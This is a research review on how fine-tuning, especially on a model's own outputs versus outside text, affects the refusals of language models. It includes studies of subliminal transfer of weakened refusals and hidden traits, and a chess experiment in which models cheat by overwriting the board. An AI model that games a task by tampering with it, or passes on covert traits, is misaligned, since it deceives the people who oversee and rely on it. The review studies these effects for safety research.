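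Two further checks suggest that the changing teacher matters. Plain SFT on the first cued teacher's answers did not raise compliance, and neither did training with the teacher frozen in its original state. This is somewhat reassuring for an ordinary own-output arm, in which the starting model writes all the answers once. But both checks used safe answers to harmful requests as training data, which probably reinforced the models' refusals, so we can't infer from them what a leftover cue would do in a dataset of ordinary questions.

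### Why didn't they run the same training without a cue?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report no arm without a cue, and with their loss it would have had nothing to learn. For a prompt x, a cue f and the answer so far, y_{<t}, the loss on each token measures the distance between these two distributions:

$$p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})$$

The teacher always has the student's current weights θ, so without f, their output distributions are identical. The KL divergence between them and its gradient are therefore exactly zero at every training step, whichever copy writes the answers.

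An unchanged harmfulness rate in such an arm would follow from the algebra, so it wouldn't measure how robust the model's refusals are. An informative own-output arm would instead use ordinary SFT on answers sampled from the starting model without the cue.

### Chat templates

A chat template is the set of markers around each message that separates the user's words from the model's. If a model wrote its answers inside the template but the training code presents the same questions as plain text, the answers are no longer a sample of the model's own behaviour. Training without the template can also hide a loss of safety.

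In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on Dolly, each with a larger model from its own family as the teacher. Half of the loss came from Dolly's reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities, so no student was trained on its own outputs. They trained one copy of each student with the chat template and another without it. The table gives the percentage of SORRY-Bench requests that each model fulfilled.

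| Student and test format | Before training | Trained without template | Trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, chat | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, plain text | 35.2 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, plain text | 19.9 | 41.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, plain text | 44.9 | 57.7 | 54.1 |

Training without the chat template appears almost harmless when the models are tested in the chat format, but much of that apparent safety comes from testing them in a different format from the one they trained in. When the researchers tested the same models in plain text, the share of requests the models fulfilled was 13 to 21 points higher than before training. For Qwen, training without the template even did slightly more damage than training with it.

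The protection was also incomplete in the chat format. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the Llama model's rate rose from 12.2% to 29.8% after training without the template and to 39.8% after training with it.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training without the chat template when safety is the main concern, then using the model in its normal chat format. That may help a developer, but it could ruin an own-output control. If the own-output arm were trained in plain text and the other-source arm with the template, the difference in format alone could produce a large gap. Two copies of Gemma trained on the same data, one in each format, differed by 32 points. Using the template in only part of a dataset could also matter, since a Gemma model trained with it in half of the examples ended at 38.9%.

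The student's and the teacher's templates can also differ, and the researchers' figures suggest that the combination matters more than the student's template alone. Gemma's rate was 51.4% when both used the chat template, 18.3% when only the student did, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 19.2% when neither did. Using the template only for the student therefore did no additional harm, although the researchers conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage.

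The pattern also appears outside distillation. Ordinary SFT on Dolly's answers took Gemma to 28.7% on SORRY-Bench without the template and 53.2% with it. On HarmBench the order was reversed: 20.4% without the template and 13.3% with it. Researchers should therefore use the same template in every arm. Testing each model in both formats would show whether a change appears in only one.

### Reasoning text

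Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If researchers delete the reasoning and train only on the final answers, those answers lose part of the context that produced them. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 70% of the time after reasoning about it and 95% of the time when it answers at once. Training on the answers alone would pull the direct refusal rate down toward 70%, even though the model wrote every word itself. If reasoning instead made the model more cautious, the same training would make its direct answers safer.

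The end of the reasoning may be especially important for refusals. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that signs of an intention to refuse, measured inside the model, can remain steady while it reasons and then drop sharply just before the final answer. It traces the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. If an own-output arm omitted the reasoning, the model would be trained on answers without the step where this drop occurs.

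Instructions about reasoning can also change what a model writes. *ThinkSafe* tested different instructions to refuse and suggests that they may be less effective when they require extra reasoning steps than when they call for a direct refusal. Those instructions were part of a method for improving safety, so an own-output control would leave them out.

Some models let the user switch reasoning off, as Sumit and colleagues did for Qwen3-1.7B. Doing so avoids the problem if the model is also trained and tested without reasoning. The results then apply only to that mode, and the model's safety may degrade more or less when it reasons.

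### Which version of the model wrote the answers?

The model that writes the answers must have the same weights as the model that trains on them. An earlier release, a fine-tuned copy, or the same model at a different precision may answer slightly differently. For instance, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama in 4-bit form, so answers from a full-precision copy would be close to that model's own outputs but not identical.

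*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) examines, among other questions, how well such habits pass through training data. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers first trained a model to have a trait, such as bad financial advice, flattery or a mystical style they call "bliss". They then trained a fresh copy of the initial model on data that this model wrote. That copy wrote the data for the next fresh copy, and so on.

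A copy of the initial model with an added trait wrote these answers, so they were not the initial model's own outputs. With 250 or 1,000 answers in each cycle, the bliss trait stayed at about the same level, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles. A dataset from the wrong version of a model can therefore pass on that version's behaviour, even when both versions come from the same original.

Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score rose at least 15 points above that of the first trained model on a scale of 1 to 100. In their experiments with free-form documents, this happened in only 12 of 270 trials, two of which involved misalignment. In most trials the trait decayed or stayed the same, and when it did grow, the text usually became repetitive or less coherent.

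Most of these cases were also fragile. Qwen3-32B became more misaligned over the cycles when each new dataset had 30 documents, but not when it had 50. The researchers also repeated several cases of amplification from separate experiments that used chat answers. When they kept the original trait-trained model but changed the random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained that first model, the trait grew in only one of 170. A result from a single series of models could therefore depend heavily on chance in how the first model was trained.

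### Why restarting from the initial model matters

When every cycle starts from the initial model, only the data connect one cycle to the next. Weight changes that don't show up in the answers are lost, and each copy learns the trait imperfectly. If each cycle continues from the latest model instead, earlier changes stay in the weights and later ones add to them.

The difference was clearest with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answer as the preferred one and the initial model's answer as the rejected one. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the previous model, but when each cycle restarted from the initial model, they grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and stopped growing after the second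 cycle.

The researchers found no amplification when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct repeatedly on its own documents without restarting, so continuing from the latest model was not enough by itself to cause it. DPO pushes the model in a consistent direction because every pair rewards it for moving further from where it began, while plain training on its own samples has no such built-in direction. In one exception among the chat experiments, a trait of hopelessness could grow with or without restarts, though again only when the researchers kept the same first model.

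These experiments measured personality traits and bad advice, with only 12 test questions per trait, and did not measure refusals of harmful requests. They still give a reason to start each repeat of the own-output run from the original model rather than from the result of the previous run. Having the original model write a new set of answers for each run would also show how much the result depends on one particular sample.

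## What in text from another source does the damage?

Nobody has yet isolated what it is in text from another source that weakens a model's refusals. For the loss of abilities such as mathematics, the best evidence suggests that the cause is an unfamiliar style of reasoning. For refusals, the clearest result is that training on a harmless answer can weaken them if the model would have refused the question. But models refuse few ordinary questions, so this probably explains only part of the loss.

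A gap between the own-output arm and the other-source arm shows that the source of the answers matters. It doesn't show why, because two writers differ in several ways at once:

- Quality: the other writer may be less capable, and the model may copy that.
- Probability: the model may find the other writer's wording improbable, which leads to larger updates.
- Style and format: the other writer may open, structure and lay out answers differently.
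- Length: the other writer's answers may be much shorter or longer.
- Willingness to answer: the other writer may answer questions that the model would refuse.

These differences often occur together. The human-written answers in Dolly are much shorter than Llama's own and much less predictable to it, so neither Fraser and colleagues nor Schaffelder and Gatt could tell which difference weakened Llama's refusals.

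### Why do models lose ability when they imitate other models?

The researchers who ran the pirate experiment have made the most systematic attempt to separate such explanations, though they measured ability rather than safety. They trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to Alpaca questions, then tested the trained models on instruction-following (IFEval), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and olympiad problems. Scores on the first two tests mostly held up, but some of the models became much worse at mathematics. Removing the few mathematics questions from Alpaca made no difference.

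Copying a weak teacher may make the damage worse, but students can also lose ability when the teacher is stronger than they are, as Qwen models did after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Students of weaker teachers tended to lose more, but a line fitted to the results still predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally good. Much of that trend came from the Llama models, and without them the correlation fell to 0.39.

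The researchers next considered whether improbable text causes large, erratic updates. The perplexity of the teacher's answers, measured with the student's probabilities, was only weakly related to the damage. They also trained students on a teacher's lists of three-digit numbers, which had a higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm.

This is good evidence that perplexity isn't the main cause, but it doesn't rule out the distance between the two models as the cause. Perplexity depends on the student's average loss on the teacher's text, which is the entropy of that text plus the KL divergence from the teacher to the student. If a teacher chose three-digit numbers at random, each number would add about 6.8 nats to the loss (the natural logarithm of 900), even for a student with the same probabilities. The perplexity would be high, but the KL divergence would be zero and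 the student would have nothing to learn.

A third hypothesis was that training on another model's text acts like adding random noise to the weights. Noise should make a student worse in every context, so the researchers tested whether they could confine the damage to one. They labelled half of the training examples "mode A" and used the student's own answers for them. The other half were labelled "mode B" and used the teacher's answers. The trained students were worse at mathematics in mode B but not in mode A.

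When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, Qwen models showed the same separation, but Llama-70B got worse in both modes. The test also doesn't rule out noise as a partial cause, because training on the student's own answers could have repaired the damage in mode A.

### Can a model reason in someone else's style?

The researchers favour a fourth hypothesis, that the student adopts a style in which it reasons badly. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning in its own style, and that skill may not carry over to other styles. Qwen models, for instance, usually format mathematics with LaTeX and markdown, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama-8B's answers.

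The strongest evidence that style causes the damage is how easily the damage can be undone. After students had trained on Llama-8B's answers, the researchers briefly trained them on answers the students had written before that. These answered general chat questions, yet training on them usually restored most of the lost performance in mathematics. The ability must have survived, because so little unrelated data could hardly have taught it again. But training on a model's own earlier answers pulls all of its behaviour back toward an earlier state, so the recovery shows that the damage was shallow but doesn't prove that style caused it.

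Other tests support the same conclusion. When the researchers began a damaged Qwen model's solution with some text from the original Qwen, its performance improved much faster than that of Llama models given the same text. This suggests that the text helped the damaged model return to its usual style, as well as solving part of the problem. Two Qwen3 models that can reason before they answer also kept more of their ability when the training covered only the final answers, not the reasoning.

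The researchers also put examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them for the test. This was meant to teach the student to use the teacher's style only when it saw such examples. It sometimes prevented the damage in Qwen-235B and DeepSeek but was less effective in Llama-70B and Qwen-4B. Examples of Qwen's answers, which served as a control, never helped. The researchers consider each of these results weak on its own but find them convincing together.

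This explanation may not apply to refusals, because the damage appeared mainly in long solutions, while a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses. Style could still matter if its refusals depend on how it usually opens an answer, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Does leaving out improbable words help?

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, attribute more of the damage to the text's low probability under the model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on other tests fell by an average of 34.7% after training on reference solutions to programming problems, but rose by 3.1% after training on its own correct solutions.

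They then trained on the reference solutions again but excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4) from the loss, so the model still read these tokens but didn't learn to produce them. These were roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens, and the average fall was only 0.2%. The text had the same author as before, so the harm can't come from the author alone.

However, a control experiment on Gemma-2-2B makes the role of improbable tokens less clear. Ordinary training on the reference solutions lowered the model's scores by 38.2%. Ignoring a random quarter of the tokens reduced the drop to 8.6%, and ignoring the most predictable quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Only ignoring the improbable tokens prevented the drop entirely, but most of the benefit came from ignoring a quarter of the tokens, whichever they were.

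Wu and colleagues also tested whether improbable tokens do harm only because they move the weights further. They trained Llama on the full reference solutions with stronger regularisation to limit the movement. In one run the weights moved about as far as in the run without improbable tokens, but scores on the other tests fell by 11.2%. Training on Llama's own solutions moved the weights about twelve times as far without such harm, so the direction of the movement must matter as well as its size.

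These results conflict with the style hypothesis less than they seem to. Improbable tokens often occur where another writer phrases or arranges something differently than the model would, so ignoring them also removes much of that writer's style. When most of an answer's words are predictable, a few such tokens can have little effect on its average perplexity. That could explain why average perplexity predicted little when the researchers compared teachers, while removing individual tokens made a large difference.

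The implications for safety are less clear, because the models that Wu and colleagues tested for safety had apparently forgotten very little. They conclude that a model can forget a great deal and still refuse, since Gemma refused 98.5% of harmful requests before training on the reference solutions and 98.8% afterwards. But next to these refusal rates they list an average fall of only 1.7% on the other tests, not 38.2%. For Llama they list 1.6%, which matches a run at a learning rate of 0.0000001.

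### Rewriting answers in the model's own words

In 2024, Yang and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning harms a model because the training answers differ from what the model would write. They therefore had the model rewrite those answers before fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies from Llama-2-7b-Chat after training on the original answers and after training on the rewritten ones. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MagiCoder contains programming tasks, and OpenFunctions contains examples of software tool use. LIMA is a small general collection from several sources.

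| Training data | Plain requests, original | Plain requests, rewritten | With adversarial suffix, original | With adversarial suffix, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Alpaca | 13.5 | 3.9 | 47.3 | 13.9 |
| Dolly | 18.3 | 3.7 | 73.5 | 27.3 |
| LIMA | 18.7 | 5.6 | 41.9 | 21.9 |
| GSM8K | 17.9 | 12.9 | 45.2 | 34.4 |
| MagiCoder | 3.3 | 2.1 | 16.4 | 11.4 |
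| OpenFunctions | 1.7 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 5.6 |

On Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA, rewriting prevented 65% to 93% of the increase in unsafe replies, but on GSM8K it prevented less than a third. Yang and colleagues kept the original wording of any solution whose rewrite reached a different final answer. They also trained on GSM8K for five epochs, compared with two for the three general datasets.

The comparison keeps the prompts and reference content the same and changes how the model expresses that content. This suggests that expression matters a great deal, at least for general questions. But rewriting changes probability, style and length at once, and can also add content. In one example, the original answer names three types of machine learning in a single sentence, while the rewritten answer explains each in a numbered list.

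Yang and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten answers in the training data. When the share was higher, the weights moved less, the trained model's replies stayed closer to the original model's, and safety was better. This supports their explanation, but it can't separate the effects of the properties that changed together.

The use of typical refusal phrases to measure safety may exaggerate the benefit of training a model on its own outputs. A model trained on Dolly's human answers might decline a request in unusual words, which the test would count as unsafe. A model trained on its own wording would be more likely to keep the phrases that the test counts as refusals.

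Their results also show why we can't use tests of ability to measure safety. General knowledge scores barely changed after training on either version of the answers, even where training on the original version greatly increased unsafe replies.

### Does a model's own text make it safer?

Training on a model's own text seems to preserve its existing behaviour, including behaviour developers may not want. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The training also made it refuse harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. To limit this, they added about 5,000 harmless prompts with answers from either an outside dataset or Qwen3-8B itself.

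After fine-tuning on the outside answers, the model refused 15.2% of the harmless test requests. After fine-tuning on its own answers to nearly the same prompts, it refused 5.2%, much closer to the original model's 2.0%. In a second version of the experiment, using the model's own answers lowered the rate from 25.2% to 4.4%. But it also made the model give unsafe replies to slightly more of the harmful requests. This too brought the model closer to the original, which had given unsafe replies to about 26% of them.

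The researchers checked that the model's own answers were not refusals, but didn't check the outside answers in the same way. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the source.

Their training method also makes the result hard to compare with ordinary SFT. On harmless prompts, the model was trained to match the original model's probabilities at each token of the answer, rather than to imitate the answer. Even training on outside answers therefore didn't directly push it to copy their style. The model's own text may have worked better because it preserved those probabilities on the kind of text the model itself would write.

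### Answers to questions the model would refuse

A harmless dataset can contain questions that a safety-trained model would refuse, perhaps because they sound dangerous. If another writer answers them, each answer trains the model to respond where it would have refused. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that this can also weaken refusals of requests that are actually harmful.

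They compared datasets that had the same kind of harmless answers but differed in how inclined the model was to refuse the questions. A judge scored replies to harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 2.82 after training on questions it was more inclined to refuse. Two other models showed the same pattern, with smaller increases.

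A more tightly controlled test used the same 100 answers each time and changed only how strongly the model was inclined to refuse the questions. The stronger the inclination, the more harmful the model became after training. The quality, style and length of the answers can't explain this, because the answers were identical. Their probability may still play a part, since a helpful answer is improbable when the model is inclined to refuse.

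The two-way example from the theory of own-output training shows why it matters who wrote the training text. If a model refuses a harmless question with probability 0.90, we would expect ten of its own responses to include nine refusals and one answer. The combined effect of the nine refusals on the model's refusal logit cancels the effect of the one answer.

If another writer answers the question all ten times, each answer lowers the logit by 0.90 times the learning rate, and no update cancels another. The total drop is 9 times the learning rate if we compute every update from the original model. The own-output arm therefore removes this source of damage on average, even if we don't know which questions are involved.

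Questions that provoke refusals probably do not cause most of the damage in ordinary datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 3% of 200 ordinary Alpaca instructions. When questions that the researchers designed to provoke refusals made up a tenth of the training data, a smaller Llama model scored 1.33, compared with 1.04 for ordinary data. But a model may lean toward refusing some questions that it ends up answering, so counting refusals could underestimate the effect.

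Wang and colleagues also kept the ordinary questions and took the answers from a less strictly aligned model. The score was 1.24, only a little above the 1.04 for the usual answers. They couldn't tell whether these answers rarely conflicted with the model's inclination to refuse, or whether the conflict had little effect on harmful requests. (Whether a teacher's hidden traits can pass through harmless answers is a separate question.)

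A control meant to test their explanation directly didn't work. The researchers kept the questions that the model was inclined to refuse but trained it on refusals instead of answers. The model then refused every harmful request, but it also refused either all or two-thirds of ordinary instructions, depending on how varied the refusals were. Such a model no longer distinguishes between requests, so we can learn little from its safety score about why the original answers did damage. The researchers describe the control as unresolved.

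### Can generic drift explain the loss?

Guo and colleagues attribute much of the loss of safety to generic drift, because even examples whose gradients conflict little with safety training do damage. Using these low-conflict examples reduced the damage, but most of it remained. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled 76.2% of harmful requests after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 52.7% after training on 100 low-conflict ones, or 66.7% with a different measure of conflict.

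Both sets came from Alpaca, so this comparison varied the examples but not who wrote the answers. In a separate run, the researchers trained the same model on 100 Dolly examples with answers written by people, and it then fulfilled 66.9% of harmful requests, so the drift isn't limited to Alpaca. But Llama wrote neither the Alpaca nor the Dolly answers, so the drift may not occur with all fine-tuning.

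Without running the experiment, we can't tell whether a copy of Llama trained on its own outputs with the same settings would stay safe or lose much of its safety. With 100 examples, a batch size of 20 and five epochs, each copy received only about 25 updates, so random movements had little time to build up. But each copy also saw every answer five times. Even if Llama had written the answers itself, such a small sample would have had chance features, and repetition would have pushed the model toward them. The training was also aggressive enough to lower Llama's general knowledge score from 68.6% to 55.0%.

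The training settings have a large influence. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that ordinary Alpaca data did almost no harm to the same Llama model, but they used LoRA. Guo and colleagues also found little harm from 100 examples with LoRA, but much more from 5,000. Full fine-tuning on the model's own outputs would show whether the settings cause the damage alone or only in combination with another writer's text.

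Guo and colleagues found that much of the model's ability to refuse survives. For a version of Llama with some extra safety training, starting each reply with the opening of a refusal reduced the share of harmful replies from 85.7% to 34.9%. Training on just 10 safety examples reduced it to zero. Mathematical ability also recovers quickly after a little training on a model's own answers. But safety examples teach refusal directly, so the recovery they produce can't show whether the model stopped refusing because it had adopted another writer's style.

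Weights can also drift in a consistent direction. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, tracked how its weights moved, and compared this with the changes produced by training on harmful answers and by safety training. The weights moved steadily in the harmful-answer direction but hardly at all in the safety direction.

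The distance moved predicted the damage poorly. An automatic safety score fell from about 5 to 4 during the early, rapid movement, then fell below 1 as the movement slowed.

This direction may not be specifically dangerous. The researchers used SFT to produce the harmful reference but DPO to produce the safe one. Training on Dolly is also SFT, so some of the similarity could come from the training method. If training on Qwen's own answers moved the weights in the same direction, that would support this explanation.

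Their work also shows that risk scores calculated from raw gradients tend to be higher for examples with short answers, even when these examples don't do more damage. None of the experiments described here varied answer length alone, so we can't say how much the brevity of Dolly's answers contributes to the loss of safety.

### What if the teacher is safer than the student?

Training on another model's refusals can also make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to improve three models by training them with LoRA on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. On a separate multilingual test, o1-mini gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of prompts, fewer than any of the three models.

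After training, Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and its average across several random seeds was 19.7%. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 5.7% to an average of 8.6%. Llama-3-8B's small increase could have been due to chance. The students didn't become less safe just because their teacher was less safe than they were.

The researchers suggest three causes that may reinforce one another. Some of o1-mini's responses discuss a sensitive topic carefully instead of refusing, and these might make it harder for the students to distinguish which requests to refuse. The students might also copy and amplify o1-mini's occasional failures. Finally, training on a narrow task might make them forget what they had learned before. As evidence of forgetting, the researchers cite a drop of about five to eight points in scores on school mathematics problems.

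Leaving out the more nuanced "boundary" responses, about a third of the data, reduced or reversed the damage, which supports the first cause. But the smaller dataset would also have meant fewer updates over the same number of epochs. Training on a random subset of the same size would have shown whether the type of response or the amount of training mattered. Mathematics scores stayed about as low as with the full dataset, so the boundary responses probably didn't cause that loss.

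The study compares each student only with itself before training. The 16.6-point rise could therefore come from the training procedure, o1-mini's style or the content of its responses. The procedure is a serious possibility because the learning rate was ten times as high as in Fraser and colleagues' experiment. If Gemma became just as unsafe after training on its own responses to the same prompts, o1-mini's text would not be needed to explain the loss of safety. If Gemma stayed near 5%, o1-mini's text would be responsible, but we still wouldn't know whether its style or its content caused the rise.

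That own-output arm would be harder to interpret than one with ordinary questions, because Gemma would probably give harmful answers to some of the jailbreak prompts, and those answers would become training data. Removing them would turn the control into safety training.

*ThinkSafe* comes closer to the missing comparison. It used the prompts from SafeChain, a safety dataset with answers from a stronger outside model, but had each student model write its own answers. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful replies to 36.1% of requests on the StrongREJECT test. The rate was 57.5% after training on the outside model's answers and 9.6% after training on Qwen's own answers.

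The difference is very large, but it can't all be attributed to the source of the answers, because the method also adds an instruction to refuse and filters the answers. In a related test without the instruction, the model's own filtered answers improved safety less. The outside answers also didn't make the model worse on every test. On HarmBench, they lowered the harmful reply rate from 52.7% to 47.3%, while the model's own answers lowered it to 28.7%.

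## Can the control reveal traits passed on through harmless-looking data?

An own-output control can reveal a trait that a model picks up from another model's harmless-looking answers, as long as the starting model didn't already have that trait. Researchers have used the control to detect animal preferences, a counting skill, cheating and weakened refusals passed on through training data that never mentioned them.

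### What is subliminal learning?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes subliminal learning as a student model acquiring a teacher's traits from outputs whose meaning is unrelated to those traits. In the best-known example, Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

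*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher, with the trait in its system prompt, continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A fresh copy of the same model then trains on the remaining replies with ordinary SFT, without the system prompt, and the researchers test it for the trait. The researchers omit the system prompt from training deliberately, but an own-output arm can have the same mismatch by accident if a system prompt goes missing between generation and training.

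If the student prefers owls afterwards, the numbers may not have carried the preference. Training on thousands of number lists could disturb a model's answers in general, and owls could gain by chance. Researchers therefore have the unaltered model answer the same prompts and train another copy on those answers. Because the teacher and student are the same model, this copy is an own-output arm. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measure transfer as the difference between the two students' scores for the trait:

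$$\text{transfer} = T_{\text{altered}} - T_{\text{unaltered}}$$

Here T_altered and T_unaltered are the scores of the altered and unaltered teachers' students after training on the same number of examples. This is the second bracket of the three-arm subtraction, with an altered copy of the starting model as the other source. Unlike a person or an unrelated model, an altered copy differs from the starting model only in the alteration and its effects.

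Inspecting the data cannot replace training both students. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an attempt to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a control teacher's. The same numbers were unusually common in both datasets. A simple classifier scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. A more powerful classifier might do better.

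The two datasets also have to match, but a format filter can reject different replies from each teacher and leave the students with different prompts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports this limitation in its own experiments. That study also compared 100 students with a single control student, so any quirk of the control affected all 100 comparisons. More than one control dataset would help, because in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* the seed used to generate the data influenced the transferred trait much more than the training seed did.

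### Do weakened refusals pass through harmless answers?

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, applied this design to refusals. They altered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse less, at five strengths. The altered and unaltered teachers answered 1,000 harmless prompts. The researchers discarded broken or repetitive answers, kept only the prompts that both teachers had answered properly, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set of answers. GPT-4.1 then judged the students' replies to 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public safety benchmark.

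The table gives the percentage of JailbreakBench prompts that got an unsafe reply. In the top row, the teacher is the starting model and the student is that model fine-tuned on its own outputs. The table omits the weakest alteration, which barely changed either teacher.

| Teacher's refusals | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
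| Slightly weakened | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderately weakened | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strongly weakened | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Most strongly weakened | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

After training on their own answers, the models gave unsafe replies to one or two more prompts out of 100, which could easily be chance. The students of the most altered teachers gave unsafe replies to 33% and 60% of prompts. All the students had the same training settings, so the procedure alone can't explain those increases. The training was also fairly intensive, with three epochs at ten times the learning rate Fraser and colleagues used.

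The top row also adds evidence on whether a model stays safe when it trains on its own answers. The starting models handled nearly all the prompts safely, so this test is more like Schaffelder and Gatt's plain requests than their jailbreak test. On plain requests, the results agree with theirs and with those of Fraser and colleagues.

This own-output arm wasn't quite neutral, because König and colleagues used greedy decoding, which sharpens a model's existing choices, and stopped every answer at 256 tokens. The altered teachers had the same settings, so the settings are unlikely to explain the large gaps between students. But ordinary sampling and longer answers might have changed the own-output figures of 2% and 6%.

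To measure how much of the teacher's change reached the student, the researchers calculated a transfer ratio:

$$\tau = \frac{H_{\text{altered student}} - H_{\text{own}}}{H_{\text{altered teacher}} - H_{\text{start}}}$$

The ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or about 0.61, for the most altered Qwen teacher and (33 − 2)/(97 − 1), or about 0.32, for Llama. The own-output arm sets the zero point, so the ratio excludes any change that training causes by itself.

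Llama's results also show that a teacher can be unsafe without clearly affecting its student. One Llama teacher gave unsafe replies to 45% of the prompts, but its student did so for only 5%. With 100 prompts, that is too close to the own-output arm's 2% to tell the two apart. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training protects the student until the teacher is badly compromised. But they didn't vary the amount of training data, and a larger dataset might have revealed a difference.

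Dong and colleagues found that unsafe behavior can increase sharply with the amount of training data. They gave a teacher a malicious system prompt, had it write only numbers, and tested its students on 300 prompts. The control student gave unsafe answers to 2.0% of them. The malicious teacher's students did so for 10.7% with 10,000 training examples, 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000. Human annotators who didn't know which model had written each answer found slightly higher rates in the same order.

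In an experiment on preferences, Dong and colleagues kept the number of training rows at 60,000 and varied how many were distinct. The trait became stronger with more distinct examples. A small pilot study could therefore find no difference between the arms even if the full dataset would pass on the trait.

Students trained on the malicious teacher's numbers were about as likely as before to begin their replies to harmful requests with a refusal such as "Sorry", even though many of their answers to open questions had become unsafe. Measuring only refusals, a common sign of safety, would have missed this change. Side effects can also include changes in behaviour that resembles refusal. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured a particular politician seemed to make a Qwen model less reluctant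 to discuss politicians at all.

The transfer that König and colleagues measured may not have been entirely subliminal, because their teachers wrote ordinary text instead of numbers. A teacher with weakened refusals might include fewer warnings or answer borderline questions more directly, and a student could learn these habits from the visible wording. The comparison would detect both kinds of transfer without distinguishing them. The researchers also say that future work should include teachers altered in ways unrelated to refusal. Without such teachers, we can't rule out that text from any altered copy of the model would weaken a student's refusals.

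### Letter counting and cheating at chess

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless data can pass on more complicated traits. In one experiment, they trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. The copy then answered Alpaca instructions, and the researchers removed every example whose prompt or answer contained words related to spelling or counting letters, leaving 11,000.

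A fresh student trained on those answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time. The own-output arm, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts with the same settings and seed, scored 26.6%. The total gain of 16.8 points splits into −0.7 points from training on the model's own answers and 17.5 from the change in teacher. If training on Alpaca had helped simply by making the model better at replying with only a number, the own-output arm would have improved too.

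Cheating at chess is closer to a safety problem. The model plays against a chess engine that it can beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. Qwen3.6-27B cheated or tried to in 10.9% of games. The researchers altered a copy to do so in nearly every game and had it write 100,000 number sequences. Three students trained on the sequences cheated or tried to in an average of 58.3% of games (62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%).

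One control student learned from number sequences generated by the unaltered model, and three others learned from teachers with random alterations as strong as the cheating teacher's. None averaged more than 7.3%. With 64 games per test, chance could explain the apparent fall from 10.9%, but not the gap between 7.3% and 58.3%.

The random alterations were probably the more informative control. Dubiński and colleagues trained the chess students to match their teacher's probabilities for each token, not just the tokens it had sampled. If they also did this in the own-output arm, the student had almost nothing to learn, and its low cheating rate would follow from the method. Students of the randomly altered teachers did have something to learn, and they still didn't start cheating more. The letter-counting experiment used sampled answers, so its own-output arm doesn't have this problem.

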